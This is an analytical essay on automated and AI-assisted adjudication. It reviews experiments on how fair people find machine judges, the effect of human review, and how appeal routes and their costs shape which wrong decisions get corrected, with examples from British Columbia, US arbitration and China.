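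Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award for overreliance on AI, apparently for the first time. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance when a draft contains no glaring mistakes. Invented citations are easy to notice, but nothing in an award shows that the arbitrator adopted a plausible draft in four minutes.

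A record of changes would supply that trace. Most software could automatically save the draft, the final version, the documents the reviewer opened and the time she spent. A two-minute review of a 200-page file is hard to defend, though a long viewing time doesn't prove that she was thinking. A person who challenges the decision should be able to see the draft and the changes. The AAA's parties agreed to a process in which the draft stays hidden, so they arguably accepted that. Nevada's claimants had no such choice, so they have a stronger case for seeing the draft.

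## Experiments on whether machine judges seem fair

Researchers usually study reactions to machine judges with vignettes, which are short written cases about invented people. Every participant reads about the same dispute, but the researchers tell some that a person decided it and others that an algorithm did. They assign these versions at random, so the difference between the two groups' average fairness ratings, called the human–AI fairness gap, should come from the decision-maker and not from differences between the readers.

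### A refused refund

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two such experiments in the United States. Some participants read a case close to a small claim, in which a man called John pays an online shop $2,500 for a camera and finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens. The shop refuses a refund, and John loses in the arbitration that its terms of sale require. Other participants read that a court kept John in jail before a drugs trial, or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Each text described the decision-maker, whether human or machine, as highly competent. Participants then rated their agreement that the procedure was fair from 1 to 7.

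The first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 participants. Those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average. The averages below are calculated from the published regression.

| Case | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap looks wider in the more serious cases, but chance could easily explain that. The type of case mattered more than the decision-maker. Participants rated a human arbitrator's refusal of a refund as less fair than an algorithm's refusal of bail. They may have believed John about the smudge, or disliked a shop that could force him into arbitration. Having a person decide on the refund raised the average fairness rating by only a third of a point, leaving it below the middle of the scale.

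In March 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the bail case with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. People disagreed widely about both kinds of judge. The kind of judge and whether there was a hearing together explained about 3% of the variation in ratings.

### What a hearing is worth

Half the participants read that John had a hearing. In the machine version, he spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm to use. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points on average. An understandable decision raised them by about the same amount. "Understandable" meant that anyone could follow the reasoning through a flowchart and see how much each factor counted.

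In the second experiment, holding a hearing and giving an understandable decision together raised fairness ratings by 0.58 points, the same size as the gap between human and machine judges. Participants rated an algorithm that did both about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Chen and colleagues call using such improvements to make up for the machine "algorithmic offsetting".

But the improvements also raised the human judge's ratings, so the gap returns if both courts adopt them. They can offset the gap only where software can offer something that the human court does not. This is plausible in debt cases, because an evening phone hearing may be the only one the defendant can attend.

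A hearing before a machine may also be worth less than one before a person.

| Points added by a hearing | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Second experiment | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in either experiment between how much a hearing helped human judges and how much it helped machine judges, and concluded that a hearing helps both. In both experiments, however, it helped machine judges less. A simple pooling of the two puts the difference at about 0.17 points, on the border of statistical significance. A court that replaces a magistrate with a machine should expect to lose some of the benefit of a hearing, even if the machine holds one.

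The flowchart result applies better to systems with fixed rules than to language models. A court can publish its rules for late claims or excessive fees as an accurate flowchart. The reasons a language model gives deserve less trust because they may not show how it reached the result.

### Beliefs about accuracy

Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker was right, and said whether it had considered all the facts and understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case. Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by each of several beliefs.

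| Belief about the decision-maker | Share of the gap it accounts for |
|---|---|
| It is usually right | 29% |
| It considered all the facts | 27% |
| It understood John's perspective | 12% |
| John had a good chance to speak | 2% |

On this evidence, people rate machines lower mainly because they expect them to make mistakes and miss things. Voice matters, since a hearing raised everyone's ratings, but the 2% means that it explains little of the difference between the human and the machine.

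The analysis assumes that nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which nobody can verify. A participant who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it low on accuracy, thoroughness and fairness for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues adjusted for one such attitude, trust in legal authorities, but not for a dislike of machines.

If beliefs about accuracy matter, the size of the gap may be out of date, because both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed. Since then, GPT-5 has outscored federal judges in an experiment on following the law, and many people have read about chatbots that invent court cases, so public opinion of machine accuracy could have moved either way.

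Chen and colleagues estimate that the gap in perceived fairness would have shrunk from 0.59 to 0.42 points if participants had thought the algorithm as accurate as the human, so even a perfect reputation for accuracy would probably not close it. Participants had read in the bail text that the algorithm predicted "to a very high degree of accuracy", but they still thought it less accurate than the judge. A court's own assurance may therefore persuade few people. *Algorithms in the court* quotes Kim and Phillips, who argue that a robot would have to earn its legitimacy by demonstrating that it can decide fairly. A small claims court could do this by publishing the results of independent tests on old cases.

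### Reasons that fit the case

Explaining the decision properly is an easier way to narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested this on 4,250 people in Germany. The cases were an asylum seeker's request to move, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Participants saw the authority's decision, either signed by an official or labelled as fully automated.

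The researchers varied the reasons given for a decision. In the daycare case, some participants saw only a refusal. Others also saw an uninformative sentence saying that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". A third group saw the general criteria, such as capacity and distance from home. Two more groups also learned about the mother's own application. One was told that the centres she had chosen were full, and the other that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

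The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a human decision given without reasons. The estimates cover all three cases and adjust for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| A reference to the regulations | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
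| Why this application failed | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Giving reasons specific to the case cut the gap between human and machine decisions to around 0.2 points. The reasons raised ratings of the machine significantly more than ratings of the human, unlike the hearing in the American experiments. An automated decision with a specific reason also scored well above a human decision with none. Many small claims judgments, especially defaults, come with no explanation a layperson could use.

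For the woman in the Massachusetts debt case, a specific reason might be, "You owe $1,800 because the bank's statement shows that balance and records no payment after March." This would improve her opinion of the court, and she would also learn that her $600 payment is missing from the file and that she needs to prove she made it.

The second row of the table shows that an empty sentence about regulations raised a human official's ratings about half as much as a real explanation did. In the university case, when a person had made the decision, participants rated the empty sentence as highly as a specific reason. People can evidently feel better treated without learning anything, and software can add a polite, empty paragraph to every judgment at no cost. Designers should judge reasons mainly by whether a losing party can use them to find a mistake, and only secondarily by the ratings.

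### A person who reviews the machine

Most courts and agencies that let software draft decisions keep a person in the process. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) examined what that person adds in two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants read about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. The mixed procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the person did very little checking. The human review was described to participants as either thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the research.

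Earlier results from Germany were similar. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked participants to rate four ways of making public decisions about policing, school places and refugee placement. Participants gave the highest ratings to a person who used the machine's prediction as extra information, and the lowest to a machine acting alone. They cared much less whether a person did all the work or relied mostly on the machine.

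*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that 264 participants rated an AI judge's decision as less fair than a human's, and a mixed decision as about as fair as a human's. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 88 people. An experiment that small can easily miss a difference as large as the whole gap in the American experiments of 2020 and 2021, so it is weak evidence that the mixed decision matched the human one.

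*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports a less reassuring result. The study recruited 1,800 Americans, half for a bail case and half for a sentencing case. In every version a human judge was in charge, but relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool.

| Average score | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
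|---|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Positive minus negative words chosen | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Here a judge who consulted the tool lost a little support, and one who deferred completely to it lost more. In the last column, a person was still the judge but rubber-stamped the tool's decisions. So the two American results conflict unless people distinguish between a quick check and no check. They may, because a brief review suggests that the judge could have stopped a bad decision, while a judge who relies fully on the tool has given up that chance.

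The wording of the questions may also explain part of the difference. Most of the questions Fine and colleagues used to score fairness and legitimacy were about judges in general, such as whether "Judges are fair and impartial". The drop was far larger in the bottom row, where participants chose words to describe the judge they had just read about. Reading one story about a deferential judge seems to lower people's opinion of that judge a great deal, but their opinion of judges in general only slightly.

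Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 article of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. The public might give a reviewer who signs almost every draft the same ratings as one who checks carefully. An experiment could test this by showing participants the reviewer's record, such as the number of drafts she changes and the minutes she spends on each. If ratings fell when people learned that she changes one draft in 200, their original reassurance would have depended on not knowing how rarely she makes changes.

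A human reviewer can also make decisions less fair. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes Ho's research on real criminal courts, which found that following AI recommendations reduced imprisonment and reoffending. The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences. But judges appeared to misapply them when it came to race, and racial bias persisted. People who read a vignette saying only that "a judge makes the final decision" can't take this into account.

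### Which disputes people would give to a machine

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, found that people rated algorithms as less fair than humans in some studies and as equally fair or fairer in others. Some of this variation depends on the task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite Nagtegaal's finding that public employees thought algorithms were fairer for simple tasks and people were fairer for complex tasks that are hard to express in numbers.

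Fujita and Watamura (2026), in *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI*, asked 1,384 people in Japan how acceptable an AI decision would be in 46 legal disputes. The answers fell into two groups. Participants strongly preferred a human for disputes about personal relationships. They were more open to AI for disputes about institutions and procedures, though they still preferred a human in most of these. In a second study, with 596 people, acceptance also varied with how emotionally involved the parties were and how typical the dispute was.

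Yalcin and colleagues ran two experiments on divorce cases, with 1,822 participants. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that people in these experiments trusted a human judge more than an algorithm.

If the Japanese pattern holds elsewhere, a money limit will not match public opinion very well. People would probably accept a machine more readily for a $300 unpaid road toll than for a $300 loan between two estranged sisters. Low stakes also do not reliably make machines more acceptable. In the experiments with John, the gap was not significantly smaller for a refund than for a prison sentence. Araujo and colleagues, also cited by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, found that people rated algorithms as fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, such as criminal charges, but not for a parking fine.

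Acceptance of a machine judge depends on the person as well as the dispute. In the second study by Fujita and Watamura, people's expectations of AI were the strongest predictor of acceptance, with an effect size equivalent to about a quarter of the variation. Such expectations can change quickly, so a court that used a 2026 survey to choose which cases to automate might need another survey within a year or two.

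Control over the result may also make a decision seem fairer. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people thought an algorithm's division of resources was fairer when they could adjust it. Parties to a lawsuit cannot adjust the judgment, but they could correct the software's summary of the facts, as the American Arbitration Association's system allows, or choose to have a magistrate decide instead.

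### Race and distrust of courts

Fine and colleagues cite survey data in which 84% of Black American adults said courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people. People who expect bias from a human judge might prefer a machine, but the experiments only partly support this idea.

The best evidence in its favour comes from the research behind the 2026 article. According to NJB, Black participants also rated algorithms below human judges, but by a significantly smaller margin than white participants did. An experiment by Miller and Keiser, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise, offers a possible explanation. Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local force.

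A smaller gap between the human and machine ratings does not necessarily mean more trust in machines. If, for example, white participants rated the human 5.0 and the machine 4.4, and Black participants rated them 4.3 and 4.0, the gap would be half as large among Black participants even though they trusted both less. A court that reported only the gap would present Black participants' lower trust in its judges as support for automation.

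Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the gap completely among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. People who doubt that a judge would treat them fairly have less reason to feel safer when that judge has the last word. An average can therefore hide that human review does least for people with reason to worry about the reviewer.

The racial findings of Fine and colleagues are less certain than their summary suggests. Their study included equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white participants, and they concluded that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than the other two groups did. But Black participants gave higher ratings on average across all the versions, including the one in which the judge used no AI. The more relevant comparison is how much AI lowered each group's ratings, and the difference for Black participants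 could have been due to chance on both fairness and legitimacy. For fairness, the pattern also varied between the bail and sentencing cases, so it supports no simple conclusion.

One of the clearer findings of Fine and colleagues is that people who thought judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves. This link was significantly stronger among Black participants than among white ones. It is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary how much the judges trusted the tool, and people who trust AI may assume that judges do too.

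Income is the larger omission for anyone worried that rich and poor receive different justice. These researchers chose or balanced their samples by characteristics such as age, gender, race, education and politics. Someone whose wages were garnished after a default may see both magistrates and machines very differently from a typical survey participant, but the researchers did not publish separate results for such people.

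### From ratings to legitimacy

The argument linking these ratings to the authority of the courts is that people see a machine's procedure as less fair, so they believe less in the court's right to decide, and therefore obey the law less. Tyler's research supports the later steps for human authorities. The vignette studies mainly test whether people see the machine's procedure as less fair. Fine and colleagues also measured belief in the court's right to decide, but none of the studies observed whether anyone obeyed a decision.

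Participants in these studies had nothing at stake. Chen and colleagues measured voice by asking whether John would feel heard. A real debtor knows whether she made the $600 payment, cares what happens to her wages and has probably waited months for an answer. She may resent a machine far more than a participant does, or may not mind who decided as long as the payment counts. Many participants also missed important details. In the first of the two experiments, about a quarter of those who read that John had no hearing did not recall this correctly afterwards, which probably made the measured effect of a hearing smaller than the true one.

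One strength of the experiments with John is that he always lost. Surveys of real tribunal users mix winners' ratings with losers', but these experiments measure only how fair a court seems after a loss, when it is harder for it to seem fair.

The choice of comparison is a bigger problem for a small claims court. The human judge in the bail case was "very experienced", highly accurate and already informed about John's background. Few people sued over a credit card get a judge like that. A useful vignette would compare a machine that reads both sides' messages and answers within a week with a default judgment, or with a hearing of a few minutes after a long wait. The gap in perceived fairness might then narrow or reverse. It might also persist if people prefer a slow, careless human to a fast machine, which would be important to know before building such a machine.

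The gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges can appear only when people know that a machine was involved. A court that didn't disclose that it used software could avoid any loss of perceived fairness until the press reported it. Researchers could measure the effect of finding out late by having participants rate a decision's fairness, telling them that software drafted it, and asking them to rate it again.

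Whether a court is legitimate depends on law and political principle, so even perfect data on public belief would not settle the question. The ratings are still a reason for caution, because a court's orders may be harder to enforce if the public stops seeing it as legitimate, and because people have some claim to be judged in a way they can accept.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% used surveys and another 12.4% used survey experiments. No published study appears to have followed real litigants after a machine's ruling to see whether they paid, appealed or trusted the court less. The nearest evidence, on eBay buyers' later spending and the payment of reduced traffic fines in California, does not come from defendants whom a machine had ruled against.

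A court could run the missing study with parties who say they would accept either kind of decision. It would assign their cases at random to a magistrate or to software with human review, and tell the parties which had decided their case. It would then record how many losing parties paid or agreed a payment plan before enforcement began, because money taken from wages doesn't show willingness to obey. The court would need about 1,500 losing parties in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in voluntary payment from 60% to 55%. Volunteers are not typical, and the study would miss people who never respond, but it would measure what litigants do when their own money is at stake.

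## Appeals and other ways to correct a wrong decision

Every system, human or automated, makes some wrong decisions, so losing parties need a way to get them corrected. The usual routes differ in how much of the case is re-examined and how burdensome it is for the loser to ask.

### Five routes

In an internal reconsideration, the body that made the decision looks at it again. A fresh hearing starts the case over as if nobody had decided it. On appeal, a higher court looks for mistakes, sometimes only mistakes of law. Court review, which Canadian and British lawyers call judicial review, is usually narrower. A judge asks whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, and may uphold a decision she would not have made. A defendant who lost by default can ask to reopen the judgment and have the hearing they missed.

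| Route and example | Deadline | Main cost | What the reviewer asks | Who can realistically use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration: a council parking penalty in England | 28 days | Free, but the discount for prompt payment has usually gone | Should the penalty stand? | Most people who open the letter |
| Fresh hearing: British Columbia's tribunal, small claims until July 2022 | 28 days | A second case, in court | Who should win? | People with time for a trial |
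| Appeal: British Columbia's small claims court | 40 days | Court fees and preparation | Did the judge make a mistake of fact or law? | People who can identify the mistake |
| Court review: British Columbia's tribunal now | 60 days | Filing fees, and perhaps the other side's costs | Was the decision reasonable and the procedure fair? | People with a lawyer or a lot at stake |
| Reopening a default: Utah's online small claims | Normally 15 days from the judgment | A written request | Did the defendant have a good reason for not responding? | People who hear of the judgment quickly |

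In British Columbia, a party who disagreed with the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision on a small claim could once object by filing a notice within 28 days, according to AHBL's *CRT 101*, a law firm's guide. The decision then stopped being binding, and either side could have a new trial in the Provincial Court. The province abolished this right for decisions made on or after 1 July 2022. Court review is now the only legal option for someone who disagrees with a final decision, according to the tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022 2023* (2023).

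Larger claims still go to the Provincial Court's small claims division. The loser of a trial there can appeal on questions of fact as well as law, as Clicklaw's *Small Claims Appeals* explains. A person who loses a C$4,000 dispute in the tribunal therefore has much less room to challenge the factual findings than a person who loses a C$6,000 dispute in court, even if the smaller claim matters more to the person who lost it.

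An appeal limited to questions of law would not help much either. Until the end of 2018, parties to condominium disputes at the tribunal could appeal only on such questions, and they needed the court's permission. The woman in the Massachusetts debt case complains that the bank never recorded her $600 payment, which is a question of fact rather than law.

Court review is also hard to use without help. SupremeCourtBC.ca (2023) advises people to consult a lawyer as soon as they receive a decision, and warns that applying for review does not stop the winner from enforcing the decision. The loser has to ask separately for a stay, which temporarily halts enforcement. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's guide, *What is a judicial review?*, adds that applicants may have to pay costs if they lose. If they win, the court may tell the tribunal to decide again, and the new decision can still go against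 them.

The tribunal's governing Act (BC Publications) lets the court extend the 60-day deadline only if there are serious grounds for the challenge, a reasonable explanation for the delay and no substantial hardship to anyone affected by the delay. These conditions are sensible, but a person without a lawyer has to know they exist.

Suppose review would cost a woman $250 in fees and lost wages that she could not get back. Winning would save her $600, but losing would mean paying $500 of the other side's costs. With an even chance of success, she would lose $200 on average by seeking review. She would need about a 68% chance of winning to break even. A debt buyer facing the same odds might still go to court, because a favourable ruling could help it in thousands of other cases.

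Delay adds to the burden of an appeal even where there is no fee. In the United Kingdom, *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026) counted 860,000 open cases at the end of March 2026 in the tribunals that the national courts service runs, 16% more than a year earlier. Someone appealing against a refusal of benefits may have to live without the money while she waits.

### What a court will overturn

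For types of claim in which the Act treats the tribunal as an expert, British Columbia's courts overturn its findings of fact or law only if they are "patently unreasonable". For other claims, judges correct mistakes of law but overturn a finding of fact only if no evidence supports it or it is otherwise unreasonable. They can review whether the procedure was fair in every case.

The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Sidhu v. British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2025) shows how demanding the test is. Iqbal Singh Sidhu was in a car accident on 12 April 2021 and had two years to bring a claim. He applied through the tribunal's website on 9 April 2023. On 12 April, the last day, staff sent him a request for the C$150 fee, with a payment deadline of 3 May calculated by the tribunal's software. Sidhu paid on 13 April. The tribunal dismissed his injury claim as one day late because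 it read the Act to mean that an application did not count until the applicant had paid.

The court repeated that a patently unreasonable decision is one that "almost borders on the absurd". It let the tribunal's reading stand because a tenable argument supported it, although the judge sympathised with Sidhu and called it unfortunate that the system let people apply without paying. But Sidhu also argued, for the first time at the court hearing, that the Act might give the tribunal discretion to hear a claim despite a broken rule. The tribunal had not considered this, so the court set the decision aside and told it to do so.

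Sidhu had represented himself before the tribunal but had a lawyer in court. Eighteen months after the dismissal, he had won only the chance to argue that someone should hear his claim. A program that calculates a payment date could also warn the applicant if the claim will expire before then.

Cheryl Stein had less success with an ordinary small claim. A garage had broken a part of her convertible's roof, and she said an employee then told her to lower the roof before the part was replaced. The garage said he had told her not to. Lowering it caused more damage, and she claimed C$2,999. The tribunal decided the case on paper, without a statement from the employee. It thought he was unlikely to have told her to lower the roof, and dismissed the claim.

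Stein lost in the Supreme Court and again, in November 2025, in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, which also ordered her to pay costs (*Stein v. PS Motors Ltd*, 2025). The first judge asked whether the decision was patently unreasonable, while the Court of Appeal referred to a "reasonableness standard", but the different wording did not change the result for Stein. Both courts held that the tribunal could use common sense to decide whom to believe, and that a written procedure was fair to someone who had not asked for an oral hearing.

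This is a serious limit for small disputes, which often depend entirely on whom the tribunal believes. A debtor who paid $600 in cash would have the same difficulty if a tribunal disbelieved her. The courts' deference to the tribunal in *Stein* also depended partly on human experience. If a language model had found the employee's instruction unlikely, a court would first have to decide whether the model's assessment deserves the same deference.

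Some challenges succeed. One man, Devendra, disputed the public car insurer's finding that he was responsible for a 2017 collision. Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. Civil Resolution Tribunal’s decision in car accident case* reports that the tribunal refused to decide because it thought a separate lawsuit would settle the question. The insurer had already told him that the lawsuit would not change its finding. In the judgment, quoted by BC Injury Law, the court found the refusal patently unreasonable because it would leave him with "no recourse". In a 2024 condominium case, the court set aside a decision because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed an oral hearing, although nobody had requested one. That decision is hard to reconcile with the result in *Stein*, and a person without a lawyer could not easily predict which approach a judge would take.

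The tribunal counts applications for court review but does not publish how many succeed. Its annual reports for 2022/23 and 2024/25 summarise court rulings on nine disputes, and judges changed the tribunal's decision at least partly in four of them. These figures cannot be used to estimate a small claimant's chances, because the tribunal selected the rulings and only one involved a small claim. The contractor who brought that challenge lost.

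### Arbitration awards in the United States

American courts examine arbitration awards even less closely. The Federal Arbitration Act gives a losing party three months to ask a court to set an award aside. The court can do so for faults such as fraud, evident bias, a refusal to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding her powers, but not for an ordinary mistake of fact or law. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the parties cannot add further grounds under the Act by writing them into their contract.

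A court can also correct an obvious miscalculation. This would help the Massachusetts debtor if the arbitrator added up her payments wrongly, but not if he believed the bank's incomplete statement. If she suspected that he had signed a machine's draft without reading it, she could try to argue that he had let the machine make a decision that only he had the power to make. She would need evidence, which is hard to get when the draft stays hidden.

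Businesses that choose arbitration often want this finality because it spares both sides the cost of a second round. A consumer bound by standard terms has not really made that choice. An arbitration provider could offer an appeal to a second arbitrator, but the company that writes the contract would decide whether its customers got one.

### Why few appeals can mean many mistakes

In an invented example, a court's software decides 5,000 cases in which the losing party is poor and 5,000 in which the losing party is better off. It makes 400 wrong decisions in each group, so its first decisions are equally accurate for both. For simplicity, an appeal succeeds only if the decision was wrong.

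| | Poorer parties | Better-off parties |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong at first | 400 (8%) | 400 (8%) |
| Appeals | 10 | 200 |
| Successful appeals | 8 | 80 |
| Share of wrong decisions corrected | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions left | 392 (7.84%) | 320 (6.4%) |

The software treated both groups alike, but after appeals the poorer group is left with 72 more wrong decisions than the other, a difference that testing the software alone would not reveal.

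The usual appeal statistics are misleading. Poorer parties are no more satisfied than the others, yet only 0.2% of them appeal, against 4% of the others. The software decides their cases no less accurately, even though 80% of their appeals succeed, against 40% for the others. Across the whole court, 2.1% of losing parties appeal and 42% of appeals succeed, and neither percentage is close to the true error rate of 8%.

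The share of decisions that stay wrong is the original error rate multiplied by the share of errors that nobody corrects. For the poorer group, this is 8% × 98%, or 7.84%. People who rarely appeal depend almost entirely on the first decision. Lowering their original error rate by one percentage point would spare 49 of them an uncorrected error, while doubling their correction rate from 2% to 4% would spare only eight. A designer with a small budget should usually spend it on accuracy first, unless she can find a way to correct errors without people having to ask.

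### The same tribunal with two appeal rates

British Columbia is an unusually good place to test whether a low appeal rate shows satisfaction, because the province changed how people could challenge the tribunal's decisions while the tribunal kept deciding the same kind of claim.

| Small claims | 2019/20 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Main way to challenge a decision | Objection, then a new trial | Court review |
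| Final decisions, excluding defaults | 889 | 1,081 |
| Challenges | 132 | 18 |
| Challenges as a share of those decisions | 15% | 1.7% |

At the earlier rate, the decisions of 2024/25 would have produced about 160 challenges instead of 18. Greater satisfaction among losing parties does not explain the drop, since ratings of fairness in the tribunal's surveys had fallen. Some of the 18 applications may concern earlier decisions or defaults, so the years are not perfectly comparable, but this could hardly explain such a large difference. Most people who would once have objected probably now find the available route too expensive or too unlikely to work.

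The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019 2020* (2020) pointed out that the 132 objections were only 2.6% of the 5,146 small claims the tribunal had completed, and took this as evidence that the tribunal was freeing up the Provincial Court. The percentage is a reasonable measure of the effect on the court's workload, but it greatly overstates how widely parties accepted the tribunal's decisions, because the 5,146 include claims that ended in settlement, withdrawal or default. Parties in default had not been allowed to object since January 2019.

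China's internet courts, which hear internet-related disputes online, report similarly low appeal rates. According to a Supreme People's Court white paper, summarised by China Justice Observer, up to 98% of parties accepted the first judgment without appealing. The three courts had concluded 88,401 cases by the end of October 2019. The summary presents the 98% figure as a sign that people widely recognise the courts' quality.

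Ordinary Chinese courts have a similar appeal rate. In *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, a news report from a Supreme People's Court press conference, Feng (2026) gives an appeal rate of 2.88% for the 6.536 million civil and commercial cases that courts nationwide concluded at first instance in 2025. The internet courts' rate of about 2% is a little lower, but it comes from an earlier year and different kinds of dispute. It is also unclear whether "up to" 98% is an average or the best result.

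The figure also does not measure how people react to a machine's decision. Ferrari and colleagues describe Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, but the white paper's total does not separate the cases in which judges used it. Some parties may not have known in time that there was a decision to appeal. Xinhua's *China's online courts reduce case handling time by half* (2019) reports that the courts had delivered 96,857 documents by telephone, email, text message, WeChat and official online accounts. These methods are quick, but a message sent to an old number does not reach the party.

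### What reopened defaults can show

Reversal rates cover only people who asked for a decision to be reversed. The Civil Resolution Tribunal publishes its rulings on requests to cancel decisions made after a party defaulted or broke the tribunal's rules.

| Period | Rulings on requests | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to March 2022 | 368 | 158 (43%) |
| 2022/23 | 67 | 51 (76%) |
| 2023/24 | 56 | 47 (84%) |
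| 2024/25 | 83 | 73 (88%) |

The approval rate has doubled, but the tribunal's default decisions have not necessarily become twice as bad. Its members may have grown more generous, or weak requests may have become rarer.

The tribunal made 1,097 default and non-compliance decisions in 2024/25. If all 83 of the year's requests concerned those decisions, then at least 73 of the 1,097, or about 7%, deserved to be cancelled, and nobody asked to cancel the other 1,014. Some of the people who lost those 1,014 cases had no defence, and some may still not know that they lost. Applying the 88% to all 1,097 decisions would give about 965 that should not stand. That is hardly believable, but the published data are consistent with a figure well above 73.

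A cancelled default also doesn't mean the result was wrong. The case goes back into the tribunal's process, and the respondent may still turn out to owe the money. The tribunal has more flexible rules than the courts for delivering notices, which makes claims easier to bring. Defaults therefore have to be easy to cancel, because otherwise these rules would help applicants but be unfair to people who never heard about the claim.

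A high reversal rate sometimes reflects a high error rate, as it did with Michigan's MiDAS system, but the state could confirm this only by reviewing all the fully automated findings.

Reversals can also depend on how the other side behaves. Drivers in England can appeal for free to an independent adjudicator after a council rejects their objection to a parking penalty, and some win because the council does not contest the appeal. A published success rate mixes those cases with ones in which an adjudicator found the penalty wrong. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a platform's decision, such as the removal of a post, before a certified outside body for free or for a nominal fee. The body's decision does not bind the platform, so a reversal corrects a wrongful removal only if the platform restores the post.

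### Safeguards that do not depend on an appeal

Automatic referral sends certain decisions to a person without anyone having to ask, so it would reach more people who take no action than any other safeguard. In the invented example, a reviewer who checked all 5,000 decisions against poorer parties and caught half of the mistakes would correct 200 wrong decisions instead of eight. The final error rate would fall from 7.84% to 4%. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 830 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

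The estimate assumes that the reviewer really checks, which is far from certain. It is also too optimistic for defaults, because the reviewer would see only the claimant's side. Before signing a default, she should try to phone the defendant. If nobody answers and the proof of delivery is weak, she should refuse the default and order the claimant to deliver the papers again.

Free fresh hearings are the best remedy for people who know they have lost and can explain why. The loser does not have to find a legal mistake or show the decision was absurd, and a new decision-maker can ask about the cash payment. The demand appears manageable, given the 132 objections in British Columbia. If 15% of losing parties used the right today, the province would need to hold about 160 hearings a year.

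The old version had two faults, however. It excluded parties who had defaulted, although 1,692 small claims ended in default or non-compliance in 2019/20, nearly twice as many as ended in a contested decision. It also cancelled the decision as soon as either side objected. A contractor who had lost to a homeowner could cancel her order by filing a notice, leaving her to start again in court or give up. A business with staff to handle the paperwork could use this to wear people down.

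A better version would suspend the first decision instead of cancelling it, and the court would arrange the new hearing itself. Individuals could request one for free, while a company that brings hundreds of claims a year would need to show that the first decision was probably mistaken. Defendants who had defaulted could also request one, and their deadline would run from the day they learned of the judgment. Under Utah's rule, the 15 days normally run from the date of the judgment, so they may end before the first deduction from a defendant's wages.

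Both kinds of hearing work better if the decision states the fact that settled it. The British Columbian Act requires reasons for final decisions after a hearing, but a person can receive three pages of reasons and still not see what to challenge. The decision should open with the decisive fact, then explain what to send if that fact is wrong, where to send it and by what date. Software can do this at almost no cost, though it won't help people who never open the letter. In a related theoretical argument about legitimacy, Abiri says that institutions using AI should offer short, plain-language reasons and a predictable second look with published timelines.

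The last safeguard, random re-decision, mainly measures errors. The court picks, say, 300 decisions that nobody appealed and gives the files to a judge who cannot see the original results. If the judge reaches a different result in 24 cases, the estimated rate of disagreement is 8%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. At half an hour per file, this takes 150 hours, or about a month of one judge's time.

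A second judge should decide the same files independently, because not every disagreement is the machine's mistake. If the two judges differ in 5% of cases, much of the 8% may reflect how hard the cases are. Judges reading only the files cannot see what is missing from them, so someone should also contact the losing parties in the sample and ask whether the record leaves anything out. Only this step could uncover the unrecorded $600.

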